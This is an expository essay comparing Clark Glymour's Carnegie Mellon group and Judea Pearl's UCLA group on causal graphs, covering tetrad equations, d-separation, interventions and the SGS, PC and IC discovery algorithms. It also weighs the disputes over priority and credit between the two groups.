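# Clark Glymour and Judea Pearl: two programmes of causal inference compared

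## Two research groups and the graphs they came to share

Causal inference is the study of how to learn from data what causes what, and how to predict the result of changing something. Much of the modern subject rests on the directed acyclic graph (DAG), a set of points that stand for variables, joined by arrows, with no path of arrows leading back to its start. From the 1980s, two American groups built theories of causation on DAGs. The philosopher Clark Glymour worked with Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines in Pittsburgh, first at the University of Pittsburgh and later at Carnegie Mellon University. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked with his students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Different problems led the two groups to DAGs, and Glymour's group did not know Pearl's work until about 1988.

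### Tetrad equations and the TETRAD program

In 1982 Scheines was a graduate student starting a thesis with Glymour on causality in the social sciences. He recalls in *Computation and Causation*, a survey he wrote nearly twenty years later, that he took refuge from the philosophical literature in structural equation models. Sociologists usually write causal hypotheses in this form, with each variable equal to a weighted sum of its direct causes, plus noise. A researcher would typically propose one model, estimate the weights and test the fit. But as Glymour wrote in *Rabbit Hunting* (1999), many different models may pass the same test, and standard practice had no way of finding the others.

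Glymour thought the work of Charles Spearman, an early twentieth-century psychologist, might contain a tool for finding them. Suppose that four test scores have a single common cause, which Spearman took to be general intelligence, and no other connection. If every variable is scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and the cause acts on the scores with strengths ("loadings") of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, then the correlation between any two scores is the product of their loadings, so r₁₂ = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Four scores can be split into two pairs in three ways, and the middle column below shows the product of the two correlations in each split.

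| Split | One common cause | Two common causes, correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| r₁₂ × r₃₄ | 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024 | 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024 |
| r₁₃ × r₂₄ | 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024 | 0.315 × 0.24 = 0.0756 |
| r₁₄ × r₂₃ | 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024 | 0.27 × 0.28 = 0.0756 |

The three products are equal whatever the loadings are, because each contains all four loadings exactly once. These equalities are the tetrad equations. In the right-hand column, scores 1 and 2 share one cause, scores 3 and 4 share another, and only one equality holds. The sociologist Herbert Costner noticed in the 1960s that different hidden structures imply different sets of tetrad equations. A researcher can therefore learn something about unmeasured causes by testing the equations on data, before estimating any loadings.

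Nobody had a general method for working out which equations a given model implies. Scheines describes sessions in which he and Glymour repeated the same calculation several times and got a different answer each time, until Glymour suggested writing a program. Scheines wrote one in Pascal, and Kevin Kelly wrote a more general one in LISP. By 1984 they had an automatic procedure for correcting a model, and in 1987 Glymour, Scheines, Spirtes and Kelly published the theory in *Discovering Causal Structure*. The program was named TETRAD after Spearman's equations.

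The program started its search from a model that the researcher supplied. It computed every tetrad equation that the model implied and tested each one on the data. Adding an arrow to a model can remove implied equations but cannot create new ones, so the program looked for arrows that would remove the equations that failed and keep those that passed. Where several arrows did equally well, it explored each one as a separate branch. It stopped on a branch when any further arrow would remove an equation that the data supported.

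The standard packages of the time freed whichever coefficient most improved the fit and then re-estimated the whole model, which was so slow that they could follow only one branch of the search. Glymour reports a very large simulation study in which such packages found the true model in 11 to 13 per cent of cases, while the graphical search returned a set containing it in more than 90 per cent. A set is easier to get right than a single answer, but a model drawn at random from the set was still correct more than 40 per cent of the time. The evidence from real data was much thinner. In the only application with an independent check, the method recovered the order in which a well-known questionnaire had put several of its questions, though Glymour wrote that "perhaps we were lucky."

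The 1987 work covered only linear models and needed a starting model. It also dealt poorly with vanishing partial correlations, the other clue to causal structure in data. A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two variables when others are held constant. If X causes Y and Y causes Z, with no other connection, the correlation between X and Z vanishes once Y is held constant. In models without hidden common causes, the group could compute which partial correlations vanish when one variable is held constant. They had no general algorithm for holding two or more constant, and their search did not use partial correlations. Glymour later said that this part of the book "seems pitiful in retrospect".

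### Bayesian networks and d-separation

Pearl worked on how a machine should reason when its knowledge is uncertain. The expert systems of the 1970s used rules. *Engines of Evidence* (Pearl, 2016) recounts a shift in the early 1980s towards systems in which an expert would supply local pieces of probabilistic knowledge about a disease or an oil field, and the computer would combine them to revise its probabilities when evidence came in.

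The obstacle was the size of a full probability distribution, which takes 1,048,575 separate numbers for just 20 yes-or-no variables. Pearl (1985), in *Bayesian Networks*, a conference paper in cognitive science, argued that such a table also misrepresents how people think. People judge small clusters of related propositions quickly, and they can usually say whether two things are relevant to each other even when they cannot give a probability. He proposed storing the relevance relations in a directed acyclic graph (DAG) and attaching to each variable only its probabilities given its parents, the variables with arrows pointing directly to it. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the full distribution. A DAG together with a distribution that factors in this way is a Bayesian network.

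Scheines gives a small example, in which exposure to a virus leads to infection and infection leads to symptoms:

P(exposure, infection, symptoms) = P(exposure) × P(infection | exposure) × P(symptoms | infection)

With yes-or-no variables, the full table needs seven numbers and the product needs five. For a chain of 20 such variables, the product needs 39 numbers instead of about a million. The product relies on independence assumptions, in this case that once a doctor knows whether the patient is infected, also knowing about exposure doesn't help predict symptoms.

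In a larger graph, it is hard to see which independencies the product implies. Pearl's rule for reading them off the arrows is called d-separation. Three variables, A, B and C, are enough to show how it works if arrows join A to B and B to C but not A to C.

- In a chain, A → B → C, the outer variables are dependent in general and become independent given the middle one. Exposure, infection and symptoms are a case.
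- In a fork, A ← B → C, the same holds. Smoking stains the fingers and causes lung cancer, so stained fingers and cancer go together in the population. Among people who smoke alike, the stains carry no information about cancer.
- In a collider, A → B ← C, everything is the other way round. Let a car fail to start if the battery is flat or the tank is empty, and let each fault have a probability of 0.1, independently of the other. Knowing about the tank says nothing about the battery. Once the car has failed to start, the probability of a flat battery rises to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, and if the driver then finds the tank empty it drops back to 0.1. The two causes have become dependent given their common effect.

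The rule for longer paths combines these cases. A set of variables S blocks a path if it contains a variable on the path that is not a collider, or if the path has a collider and S contains neither that collider nor anything downstream of it. S d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them, whichever way the arrows run.

The 1985 paper already contains the product formula and this blocking rule, and it describes colliders as arrows meeting "head-to-head". In *Causal Networks* (1988, online 2013), Verma and Pearl proved that the rule is sound, so every independence it identifies from the graph holds. In *d-Separation* (1989, online 2013), Geiger, Verma and Pearl also relied on the rule's completeness, which means that it finds every independence that follows from the graph alone. They gave an algorithm that lists all these independences in time proportional to the number of arrows.

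### First contact

Scheines dates his group's discovery of this work to "around 1988". Glymour dates it to 1989, when they read Pearl's 1988 book, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, and "the lights came on". Both men were writing a decade or more later. The difference hardly affects who gets credit, because on either date the Pittsburgh group had published its tetrad work before it discovered Pearl's, and Pearl had published the blocking rule before that.

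Glymour's group saw that their linear models were a special kind of Bayesian network. If the noise terms are independent and there is no feedback, a linear model factors along its graph. D-separation then gives every partial correlation that must vanish, with any number of variables held constant, whereas the group's own algorithm could hold only one constant. The result does not require normally distributed variables, and for independence in general it does not require linearity either. Scheines calls it the general link between causal structure and observable regularity that the group had been looking for.

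In the acknowledgments of their 1993 book, *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines wrote that Pearl's 1988 book "showed us how to connect conditional independence with causal structure". They said that this connection, which held for graphs in general, "proved essential" to reliable discovery procedures, but added that Pearl's book was not mainly about discovery. They also gave part of the credit to statisticians whose papers of the early 1980s had, in their view, already laid the foundations and on whom Pearl had drawn.

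Both groups drew on the same earlier work. The geneticist Sewall Wright had drawn causal hypotheses as arrows between variables by the 1930s, and Pearl and Russell's handbook article, also called *Bayesian Networks*, likewise begins the tradition with him. Herbert Simon and Hubert Blalock derived testable constraints on correlations from such diagrams, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach observed that a common cause "screens off" its effects from each other. Harri Kiiveri and Terry Speed combined these ideas in 1982, when they proved that a general independence condition on a DAG yields the product formula.

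*Automated Search for Causal Relations*, a later tribute to Pearl by Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues, divides the credit in much the same way. It attributes the graphs and the basic independence condition to a line of work ending with Kiiveri and Speed, and d-separation to Pearl and his students and, independently, to the statistician Steffen Lauritzen and his collaborators.

The tetrad equations were still useful alongside d-separation. In the example with four test scores, the unmeasured common cause keeps every pair of scores dependent, even when the other scores are held constant. There are therefore no independencies among the scores to list, but the tetrad equations still point to a single hidden cause. The Pittsburgh group also brought the habit of reading the arrows as causes, which Pearl was more doubtful about at the time.

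### Three definitions

The arrows in a Bayesian network need only describe how a probability distribution factors, and need not represent causes. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines connected causal graphs to data through an explicit assumption, the Causal Markov condition, under which a variable is independent of everything that is not its effect, given its direct causes. The condition can fail for the variables in a graph if the graph omits a common cause of two of them.

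The condition is a theorem for systems without feedback in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and independent noise. For other systems it can be challenged. The philosopher Wesley Salmon described a cue ball that strikes two other balls. Even if we know that a collision took place, learning that one ball went into its pocket gives us information about the other, so the common cause seems not to screen off its effects. Spirtes and colleagues answered that "a collision took place" is too coarse a description, and that specifying the cue ball's exact momentum would restore the independence. That seems right for billiards. They conceded that this answer fails for certain pairs of particles in quantum mechanics, whose correlations have no such explanation unless causes can act instantaneously at a distance. They kept the condition for everyday systems because, they argued,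 experimenters rely on it whenever they treat an unexpected correlation as something to explain.

The second assumption is the converse of the first. Faithfulness, which Pearl calls stability, is the assumption that the only independencies in the distribution are those the graph implies. The 1993 book credits the definition to Pearl's 1988 book. It generalises a rule for linear models that the Pittsburgh group had used in 1987, called Spearman's principle, by which one prefers the model that implies the observed constraints whatever the values of its coefficients.

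In an experiment in Texas and Georgia, randomly chosen prisoners received monthly payments for six months after their release, and a year later their rearrest rate was the same as that of prisoners who got nothing. The project leaders concluded that payments reduce crime. They supposed that the money discouraged people from working and that unemployment leads to crime, so the payments must also have reduced crime by exactly enough to offset this. The faithfulness assumption rules out such an exact cancellation and favours the simpler explanation that the payments made no difference.

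The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objected that whether unemployment causes reoffending is an empirical question, which a preference for simple graphs cannot settle. Glymour replied that if perfect cancellation must always be taken seriously, no randomised trial could ever show that a treatment has no effect. A mathematical defence is that in a linear model the coefficient values that cancel exactly have measure zero, so coefficients drawn from a smooth distribution would practically never cancel. Spirtes and colleagues themselves conceded that a coefficient of exactly zero also has measure zero, so the same reasoning would imply that everything causes everything else. Cartwright is right that faithfulness, which rules out such cancellation, is a substantive assumption, but Glymour's reply shows how much ordinary experimental reasoning already relies on it.

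Even under both assumptions, data on independence may fit more than one graph. The chain A → B → C, the reversed chain A ← B ← C and the fork A ← B → C all imply that A and C are independent given B, and no other independence. DAGs that imply the same independencies are Markov equivalent, and no test of independence can distinguish them. The collider A → B ← C is not equivalent to any other DAG over these variables, because it makes A and C independent until B is known. In general, two DAGs over the same variables are equivalent exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders whose parents are not joined by an arrow. In their tribute, Spirtes and colleagues count the characterisation of Markov equivalence classes among the tools that Pearl and his associates supplied.

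## Predicting interventions from a graph, and who did it first

Markov equivalent graphs imply the same independences in the data, but they can imply different effects of an intervention. An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable X to the value x from outside and so cuts X off from its usual causes. Glymour's group and Pearl's group predict the result by the same operation on the graph.

### Deleting arrows

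Scheines imagines a public health policy for people who will not stop smoking. Stained fingers are correlated with lung cancer, so the authorities hand out a soap that dissolves tar and tell everyone to use it. The policy would not prevent cancer, and the graph Stains ← Smoking → Cancer shows why. Once everyone uses the soap, smoking no longer affects whether fingers are stained, so one deletes the arrow from smoking to stains. No path then connects stains with cancer, so the two are independent. Glymour used the same example in an interview with Richard Marshall for the website 3:16, where he said that the Surgeon General advised people against smoking and did not recommend gloves.

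The distribution changes along with the graph. To predict an intervention on X, one drops X's own factor from the Bayesian network's product and keeps all the others:

P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), multiplying over every variable except X

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Vᵢ. Wherever X is a parent, it takes the value x, and any combination of values in which X is not x has probability zero.

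Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, a textbook section, applies the formula to a garden in which the season affects both the rain and the sprinkler, either of these can wet the ground, and wet ground is slippery. Once somebody has turned the sprinkler on, the distribution of the other variables is

P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler on) × P(slippery | wet)

The missing factor is P(sprinkler | season). A passer-by who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained. The person who has just turned the sprinkler on can't infer either of these things, but can still expect the ground to be wet.

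X's factor is dropped because it described how X got its value before the intervention. The other factors stay because of an assumption Pearl calls autonomy, that each variable responds to its parents through a separate mechanism, which can be changed without changing the others.

An example with invented numbers shows how much seeing and doing can differ. Suppose that 30 per cent of people smoke, that 80 per cent of smokers and 5 per cent of others have stained fingers, and that 10 per cent of smokers and 1 per cent of others get lung cancer. Then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 27.5 per cent of people have stained fingers. About 87 per cent of them smoke (0.24/0.275), and their cancer rate is about 8.9 per cent. Among people with clean fingers, only about 8 per cent smoke, and the cancer rate is about 1.7 per cent.

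If the authorities set the state of everyone's fingers, the factor for stains drops out, leaving P(smoking) × P(cancer | smoking). The cancer rate is then 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 3.7 per cent, whether they scrub all the fingers clean or paint them all yellow. Seeing a stain raises the probability that the person smokes from 30 to 87 per cent, but painting one on leaves it at 30.

The same calculation works as an average over the parents of X:

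P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, pa) × P(pa), summing over the values pa of X's parents

An analyst using this version must know which variables are the parents of X and have measured them, but does not need the rest of the graph. If X has no parents, there is no arrow to delete, and observing X and setting X give the same answer. In the example, the cancer rate is 10 per cent among smokers and would also be 10 per cent in a population forced to smoke.

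All of this depends on reading the arrows as causes. The fork in the example is Markov equivalent to two chains, and all three graphs can reproduce the invented distribution exactly, but they imply different predictions about the soap.

| Graph | Cancer rate on seeing stains / clean fingers | Cancer rate on making stains / cleaning fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Stains ← Smoking → Cancer | 8.9% / 1.7% | 3.7% / 3.7% |
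| Stains → Smoking → Cancer | 8.9% / 1.7% | 8.9% / 1.7% |
| Stains ← Smoking ← Cancer | 8.9% / 1.7% | 3.7% / 3.7% |

No amount of data on these three variables could show that the middle row is wrong. People reject it because they know that stains do not make anyone smoke.

An intervention can change a variable's probabilities without fixing its value. Scheines describes one that imposes a new probability of infection on a population. One then replaces the factor for infection with the new probability. A policy may also add an arrow to the graph. In the first chapter of his 2000 book *Causality*, Pearl represents a rule of turning the sprinkler off when it rains by drawing an arrow from rain to sprinkler.

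The philosopher Nancy Cartwright doubted that such models are much use for policy, because a real policy may change many other things in the system, some of them unforeseen. If a government fixes a price, households may start hoarding, and the old equation for demand will no longer hold. Pearl replies that do(x) is then the wrong question, and that one should ask about the whole policy and write its side effects into the model. This keeps the formula valid, but one has to know the side effects beforehand, and Cartwright's complaint was that people often don't.

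### From Haavelmo to the do-operator

Economists had the main idea long before anyone applied it to graphs. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, traces it to a paper that the Norwegian economist published in 1943. Haavelmo considered two variables that influence each other:

y = ax + ε₁
x = by + ε₂

Haavelmo showed that the coefficient a differs from the slope of observed values of y against x. If a and b are both 0.5 (invented numbers again) and the two noise terms are independent and equally variable, the observed slope is 0.8. But if someone takes control of x and raises it by one unit, y rises by only 0.5. He concluded that an economist who writes such an equation has in mind an experiment in which someone sets x and watches y.

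At the end of the paper, Haavelmo applied this to a government that wants to hold national income at a chosen level. He kept the equations for consumption and investment and changed only the equation for income, adding a term for government spending that adjusts to keep income constant. He thought the procedure "only natural". Pearl calls it revolutionary because it defines the effect of a policy by a change to the model rather than by the value of a coefficient, so it still works when the equations are not linear.

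In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold simplified the step. They "wiped out" the equation for the controlled variable and put a constant in its place. This is the same operation as deleting the arrows into X, although they performed it on equations.

James Robins derived the formula in a different way in 1986, to find the effect of a sequence of treatments over time. He worked with potential outcomes, the results that each person would have under each possible treatment, and assumed that at every stage, given the past, the treatment was as good as random. Pearl has said that the Carnegie Mellon group later derived the same formula from graphs. In his view, graphs had the advantage of letting researchers state their assumptions as causal relations among variables they know something about, whereas Robins's assumptions were independencies among hypothetical outcomes, which are hard to judge.

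Scheines and Pearl date that contribution differently. Scheines writes that his group "first articulated coherently" the rule of erasing arrows in 1989, though Haavelmo had anticipated it. Pearl gives 1991. He told an interviewer that Strotz and Wold's idea "had to wait for" Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines to give it a graphical form, though he cited their 1993 book for this. In his earlier article on Haavelmo, Pearl was less generous, naming that book alongside a paper of his own from the same year.

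Scheines was writing about his own group more than a decade later, so his date needs some caution. Pearl's statement in the interview deserves more weight, because he was giving others credit that he could have tried to share. Whether the date is 1989 or 1991, the Carnegie Mellon group was the first to delete arrows. The two groups tie only if one ignores everything before the publications of 1993.

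In their 1993 book, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines also worked on predicting the effects of interventions from classes of graphs, a problem that Haavelmo did not have. A search on data often returns a class of equivalent graphs, and these may give different predictions for the same intervention, as they do in the table above. In their 2010 tribute to Pearl, Spirtes and colleagues place this work after Strotz and Wold and before the full theory of prediction that Pearl and his collaborators developed for graphs without assumptions about the form of the equations. They mention neither Haavelmo nor Robins in that sequence.

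Pearl added the do-operator, which gave interventions their own notation. A 1992 argument between the economist Arthur Goldberger and the statistician Nanny Wermuth shows why this was needed. Goldberger said that ax in Haavelmo's first equation is the expected value of y if x were fixed. Wermuth answered that it cannot be, because it differs from the expected value of y given x. Both quoted Haavelmo. In Pearl's notation, Goldberger was discussing E(Y | do(x)) and Wermuth was discussing E(Y | x), and each was right about the quantity they were discussing.

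By Pearl's account, the 1991 version of the formula required that there be no hidden common causes, and his back-door criterion of 1993 and do-calculus of 1994 relaxed that restriction. He and Alexander Balke then extended the operation to counterfactuals, questions about what would have happened had the past been different. Scheines recommends Pearl's *Causality* as the clearest book on the difference between observing and manipulating. Spirtes and colleagues write that Pearl "brilliantly turned philosopher" when he took up counterfactuals.

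### The dispute over the causal interpretation

Glymour made a larger claim in his interview with Marshall, which dates from 2018 or later. Listing what philosophers had achieved in the previous century, he said that Spirtes, he and Scheines had "created the causal interpretation of Bayes nets". He expected some readers to credit Pearl instead. But he said that Pearl, like Simon Peter, had "thrice denied" that directed acyclic graphs have a causal interpretation, and seemed to have changed his mind only when he learned of Spirtes's discoveries. Glymour did not say when or where the denials took place. He immediately added that Pearl had done "wonderful, crucial work" and was still doing it.

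Some of the best evidence for Glymour comes from Pearl. In the *Preface to the First Edition* of *Causality* (2000, online 2013), Pearl recalled that when he began his 1988 book he belonged to the empiricist tradition, and took probabilities to be the foundation of human knowledge and causality to be a convenient way of abbreviating and organising them. By the time he wrote the preface he held the opposite view, that causal relations are the building blocks and probabilities are "surface phenomena". In a footnote to *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, he admitted that in 1988 he was as "guilty" as his colleagues in statistics of putting conditional independence at the centre. He also told the interviewer that in the days of Bayesian networks his group thought about causation but "did not dare" to write down causal assumptions, and believed that it was doing statistics.

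Glymour's own group described Pearl's hesitation more mildly in 2010. Spirtes and colleagues wrote that most of the people who first worked on these graphs, including Pearl, initially rejected a causal reading. They say Pearl doubted that a search could be reliable when hidden common causes might explain the associations in the data. "We did some nudging!" they add. This doubt is about whether anyone can discover the right arrows from data. Someone can hold it and still think that an arrow known to be right stands for a cause.

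Pearl's practice was also more causal than his philosophy. In the same interview he said that his group's networks had always had causes as parents and effects as children, so "they were actually causal diagrams". Papers from UCLA used causal language in 1987 and again in June 1990, and Verma and Pearl called their 1988 paper *Causal Networks*. Such language is weaker evidence than a theory of intervention would be, and none of Pearl's accounts places such a theory at UCLA before 1993. But the language is hard to reconcile with a flat denial that the graphs could be causal.

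What the Carnegie Mellon group wrote nearer the time also counts against Glymour. The group thanked Pearl in its 1993 book, and Scheines later wrote that computer scientists and philosophers had "teamed up" to explain how causal structure produces regularities in data. Drawing causes as arrows goes back to Sewall Wright, long before either group existed.

The evidence supports a narrower version of the claim, that Glymour's group stated the assumptions that make a Bayesian network causal and used them to predict interventions while Pearl, by his own account, was still avoiding explicit causal assumptions. Their work likely influenced Pearl, since he credits them with the step of removing arrows. Glymour's impression was that Pearl changed his mind only because of Spirtes, but Glymour himself hedged this with "seems".

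### Which comes first, cause or intervention

The two groups use the same formula but start from different primitive concepts. According to a lecture slide headed *Ideal Interventions*, Pearl takes the ideal intervention as primitive and uses it to define cause, while Spirtes and his co-authors do the reverse. The slide adds a third option from David Heckerman and Ross Shachter, who thought that decision theory could define both.

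Pearl's texts largely support this. In *Causal Diagrams and the Identification of Causal Effects*, the third chapter of *Causality*, he writes that predictions about interventions rest on causal relationships and "in fact, define" them. His definition of a causal Bayesian network starts from the set of all distributions that different interventions would produce. A graph counts as causal if it fits all of them, and if each variable's probability given its parents stays the same under any intervention that leaves that variable alone. But Pearl also describes causal relations as objective physical constraints, and in his textbook section he decides the direction of an arrow by asking which variable responds to which. His account therefore relies partly on mechanisms before it introduces any intervention.

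Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines treat "direct cause" as an undefined term and use the Causal Markov condition to connect it to probabilities. An ideal intervention is then a cause that fully determines the variable it acts on and affects other variables only through that variable.

An old objection to defining cause by intervention is that the definition seems circular, because to manipulate something is to cause it to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists this as one of two standard complaints against such theories. The other is that they tie causation too closely to what humans can manipulate.

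Scheines accepts the first complaint, calling these theories "transparently circular", but prefers them to their rivals. He defines a cause much as Pearl does, saying that X causes Y if setting X to two different values would give Y different probabilities. He likes this definition because it explains why causation runs one way, separates direct causes from indirect ones, and isn't presented as a reduction of causation to something else. On the second complaint, he points out that nobody can do much to the moon, but anyone can imagine moving it and ask what would happen to the tides.

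The slide's contrast therefore fits the two groups' formal definitions better than it fits all their members. Nor has the difference kept the groups apart in practice. Spirtes and Scheines write in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* that philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists converged over two decades in their understanding of causal inference.

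## Finding a graph from data: the SGS, IC and PC algorithms

Predicting the effects of an intervention requires a causal graph, which is often unknown. Checking every possible graph against the data is infeasible for more than a few variables. If feedback is allowed, Scheines counts 64 possible graphs over three variables and about 4.7 × 10²¹ over nine. Around 1990 the two groups published algorithms that instead build a graph from the independencies in the data. Carnegie Mellon produced SGS, named for Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, and then PC, for Peter and Clark. UCLA produced IC, for "inductive causation".

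### The logic the algorithms share

All three algorithms follow the same steps.

1. Join two variables unless some set of the others, possibly the empty set, makes them independent.
2. Find each triple A – B – C in which A and C are not joined. If the set that separated A from C leaves out B, make B a collider, A → B ← C.
3. Give a remaining link a direction if the opposite direction would create another such collider or a loop of arrows.

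Step 1 works because no set can d-separate two variables that have an arrow between them. If there is no arrow, the parents of at least one of the two variables d-separate them. Step 2 follows from the d-separation rule, which implies that every separating set must exclude B if B is a collider and include B if it is not.

The output is a pattern, a partly directed graph that represents a class of Markov equivalent DAGs. Spirtes and colleagues proved that SGS and PC return a correct pattern if the data are faithful to a DAG, there are no hidden common causes, every member of the population has the same causal structure, and every independence test is correct. They called this "a strong set of assumptions that is often not met in practice", but argued that most statistical models with a causal interpretation need equally strong assumptions.

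### PC on four variables

In the earlier example, a car fails to start (X) because of a flat battery (Z₁) or an empty tank (Z₂). If this tends to make its owner late for work (Y), the true graph has the arrows Z₁ → X, Z₂ → X and X → Y. For the search to find this graph, the car must also sometimes fail to start for other reasons. Otherwise the battery and the tank would together determine whether it starts, X and Y would be independent given both, and the search would wrongly delete the link between X and Y.

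PC starts with a link between every pair of variables, six links in all. It tests whether each pair is independent, first without conditioning on other variables, then conditioning on one, then on two, and deletes a link as soon as it finds an independence.

| Variables held constant | Tests | Independencies found | Links deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | Z₁ and Z₂ | Z₁ – Z₂ |
| One | 8 | Z₁ and Y given X; Z₂ and Y given X | Z₁ – Y and Z₂ – Y |
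| Two | 3 | None | None |

The count of eight assumes that PC happens to run the two successful tests first. PC then stops, because no variable has enough neighbours left to form a set of three. The remaining links are Z₁ – X, Z₂ – X and X – Y.

The empty set separated Z₁ from Z₂, and it does not contain X, so X is a collider and PC draws Z₁ → X ← Z₂. The set that separated Z₁ from Y contains X, so X is not a collider between Z₁ and Y. An arrow from Y to X would make X a collider there, so PC draws X → Y. PC has now directed every edge without being given the time order of the events.

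The second cause makes this possible. Without data on the tank, PC would find Z₁ – X – Y and could not direct either link, since the two chains and the fork are Markov equivalent. Spirtes and colleagues concluded from this that researchers studying whether A causes B should measure possible causes of A, as well as variables that might lie between A and B.

### Fewer tests, and what they cost

An algorithm that tests every pair of n variables given every subset of the others runs n(n − 1)/2 × 2ⁿ⁻² tests, as Burgard, de Raedt and colleagues explain in the university course *Advanced AI Techniques* (2005). For four variables this is 24 tests, and PC ran 17. But a search through all subsets would also need only 17 here if it tried smaller subsets first and stopped testing a pair once it found a subset that made the pair independent, because every other variable is a neighbour of X.

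PC saves much more in larger graphs. With 20 variables there are 190 pairs and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 subsets of the other 18, so SGS may need up to 49,807,360 tests. SGS can stop testing a pair when it finds a separating set, but two variables joined by an arrow have none, so it must try all 262,144 subsets.

PC draws its sets only from the current neighbours of one of the two variables. This is enough because a variable's parents are always among its neighbours. If no variable in the true graph has more than three neighbours, PC never needs to hold more than three variables constant. There are 1 + 18 + 153 + 816 = 988 sets of at most three among the other 18 variables. PC looks at the neighbours of each member of a pair in turn, so there are 380 ordered pairs and at most 380 × 988 = 375,440 tests. This is less than a hundredth of the maximum for SGS. Spirtes and colleagues print a slightly looser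 bound of 440,800 here. The simplified formula they give after it comes to only 72,200, so it cannot be an upper bound on the first bound.

The tests are also more reliable when they hold fewer variables constant. Holding three yes-or-no variables constant splits a sample into eight groups, but holding 18 constant splits it into 262,144, most of which would be empty in any realistic study.

The disadvantage is that PC relies heavily on each answer. Suppose the sample is too small to reveal the weak dependence between a flat battery and being late. PC then deletes Z₁ – Y in the first round and records the empty set as the separator. Since X is not in that set, PC makes X a collider between Z₁ and Y, so in its output, lateness causes the car not to start. SGS would avoid this mistake because it checks every set containing X before it makes X a collider, and it would find that X separates Z₁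 from Y.

Simulations in the 1993 book support the same conclusion. With ten variables, about two neighbours each and samples of at least 1,000, PC's error rate for adding false arrows was about 20 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for SGS. PC missed fewer true arrows, with an error rate of 8 per cent compared with about 20 per cent for SGS. Both algorithms rarely linked variables that had no link in the true graph. But when variables had five neighbours on average, PC missed over 30 per cent of the true links, even with samples of 5,000.

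SGS is impractical for larger problems. In their 1991 paper on PC, Spirtes and Glymour tried the algorithm on simulated data from a linear version of ALARM, a medical network with 37 variables and 46 links. SGS would have needed over 34 billion tests for each true link. With a sample of 20,000, PC got fewer than 8 per cent of the links and 14 per cent of the directions wrong, and took under ten seconds on a workstation of the time.

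Real data seldom come with a known graph, but Spirtes and colleagues describe a case where PC's output could be partly checked against an experiment. A biologist had measured 14 properties of the soil and water at nine sites in a North Carolina estuary to learn which of them affect the growth of Spartina grass. Different regression methods selected different variables. PC linked only acidity directly to the amount of grass, at every significance level the group tried. This implied that the other variables would not affect the grass if acidity were fixed at values like those in the sample, which were nearly all below pH 5 or above pH 7. In the biologist's greenhouse experiment, salinity had little effect at pH 4 and pH 8, though it did matter at pH 6. The experiment was already in the thesis that supplied the data, so the check came after the fact, but it is still better evidence than a good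 statistical fit.

PC remains a standard method. The Tetrad manual's *PC* page calls it "the classic constraint-based causal discovery algorithm", where "constraint-based" means that it works from tests of independence. Kalisch lists it among the main algorithms in *Package 'pcalg'*, the guide to a widely available set of programs for the statistical language R, and the University of Edinburgh taught it in a 2026 course on causality. Later work has dealt with some of its weaknesses. Colombo and Maathuis (2014) studied how its output on real samples can change with the order in which the variables are listed, since each deletion alters the sets that PC tries next.

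### The publication record

Pearl's group published a search method before SGS appeared. Rebane and Pearl (1987, online 2013), in *The Recovery of Causal Poly-Trees from Statistical Data*, considered DAGs with at most one path between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Their method measures how much information each pair of variables shares. It joins the most strongly connected pairs first and skips any link that would close a loop, a procedure that Chow and Liu had published in 1968. If two neighbours of a variable are independent of each other, both must be its causes, which fixes the directions of further links downstream.

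Rebane and Pearl proved that if the data come from a poly-tree and contain no accidental independencies, the method recovers all the links and as many directions as the distribution allows. The car example is a poly-tree, so the 1987 method would already have found all three arrows, using only the relations between pairs. If a flat battery could also make the owner late in some other way, there would be four links, but the method always returns three for four variables.

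*Estimating large causal polytrees from small samples* (2022) calls this work one of the earliest attempts to reconstruct causal structure from data. It also notes that the information measure is slow to estimate and needs special assumptions about the distribution. The paper offers a replacement that avoids such assumptions and works even with far more variables than observations.

According to the 1993 book, Glymour and Spirtes proposed SGS in 1989 and published it in 1990 in a chapter with Scheines. These dates are the Carnegie Mellon group's own, but *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990), dated 18 June, supports the order of events. In it, Verma and Pearl cite a recovery algorithm in "Spirtes et al 90" and then discuss their own alternatives. They also credit the Carnegie Mellon group with the measure-zero argument for faithfulness.

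Verma and Pearl's basic algorithm has the same three steps as SGS, but it orients colliders with less work. SGS goes through every set that contains the middle variable, while Verma and Pearl add that variable to the separating set they have already found and run a single test. Spirtes and colleagues credit Pearl and Verma with an improvement to the same step of PC.

Verma and Pearl also proposed a way to shorten the search for separating sets. It begins by linking every two variables that remain dependent when all the others are held constant. In the resulting graph, the parents of any variable are all linked to one another, so the search can be limited to such fully linked groups. Spirtes and colleagues described this in 1993 as a more efficient version of SGS, though they thought it still required unnecessary computation and could involve larger sets than necessary. Their 2010 tribute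 to Pearl says that SGS and IC both had to condition on all possible subsets, which is fair to SGS but less fair to the UCLA paper because it leaves out this shortcut.

The IC algorithm, named in a 1991 paper by Pearl and Verma, looks for arrows that appear in every minimal model consistent with the data. Verma and Pearl's *An Algorithm for Deciding if a Set of Observed Independencies Has a Causal Explanation* (1992, online 2013) gave four explicit rules for the final step of orienting links. Chris Meek proved in 1995 that rules of this kind find every direction that the independencies determine.

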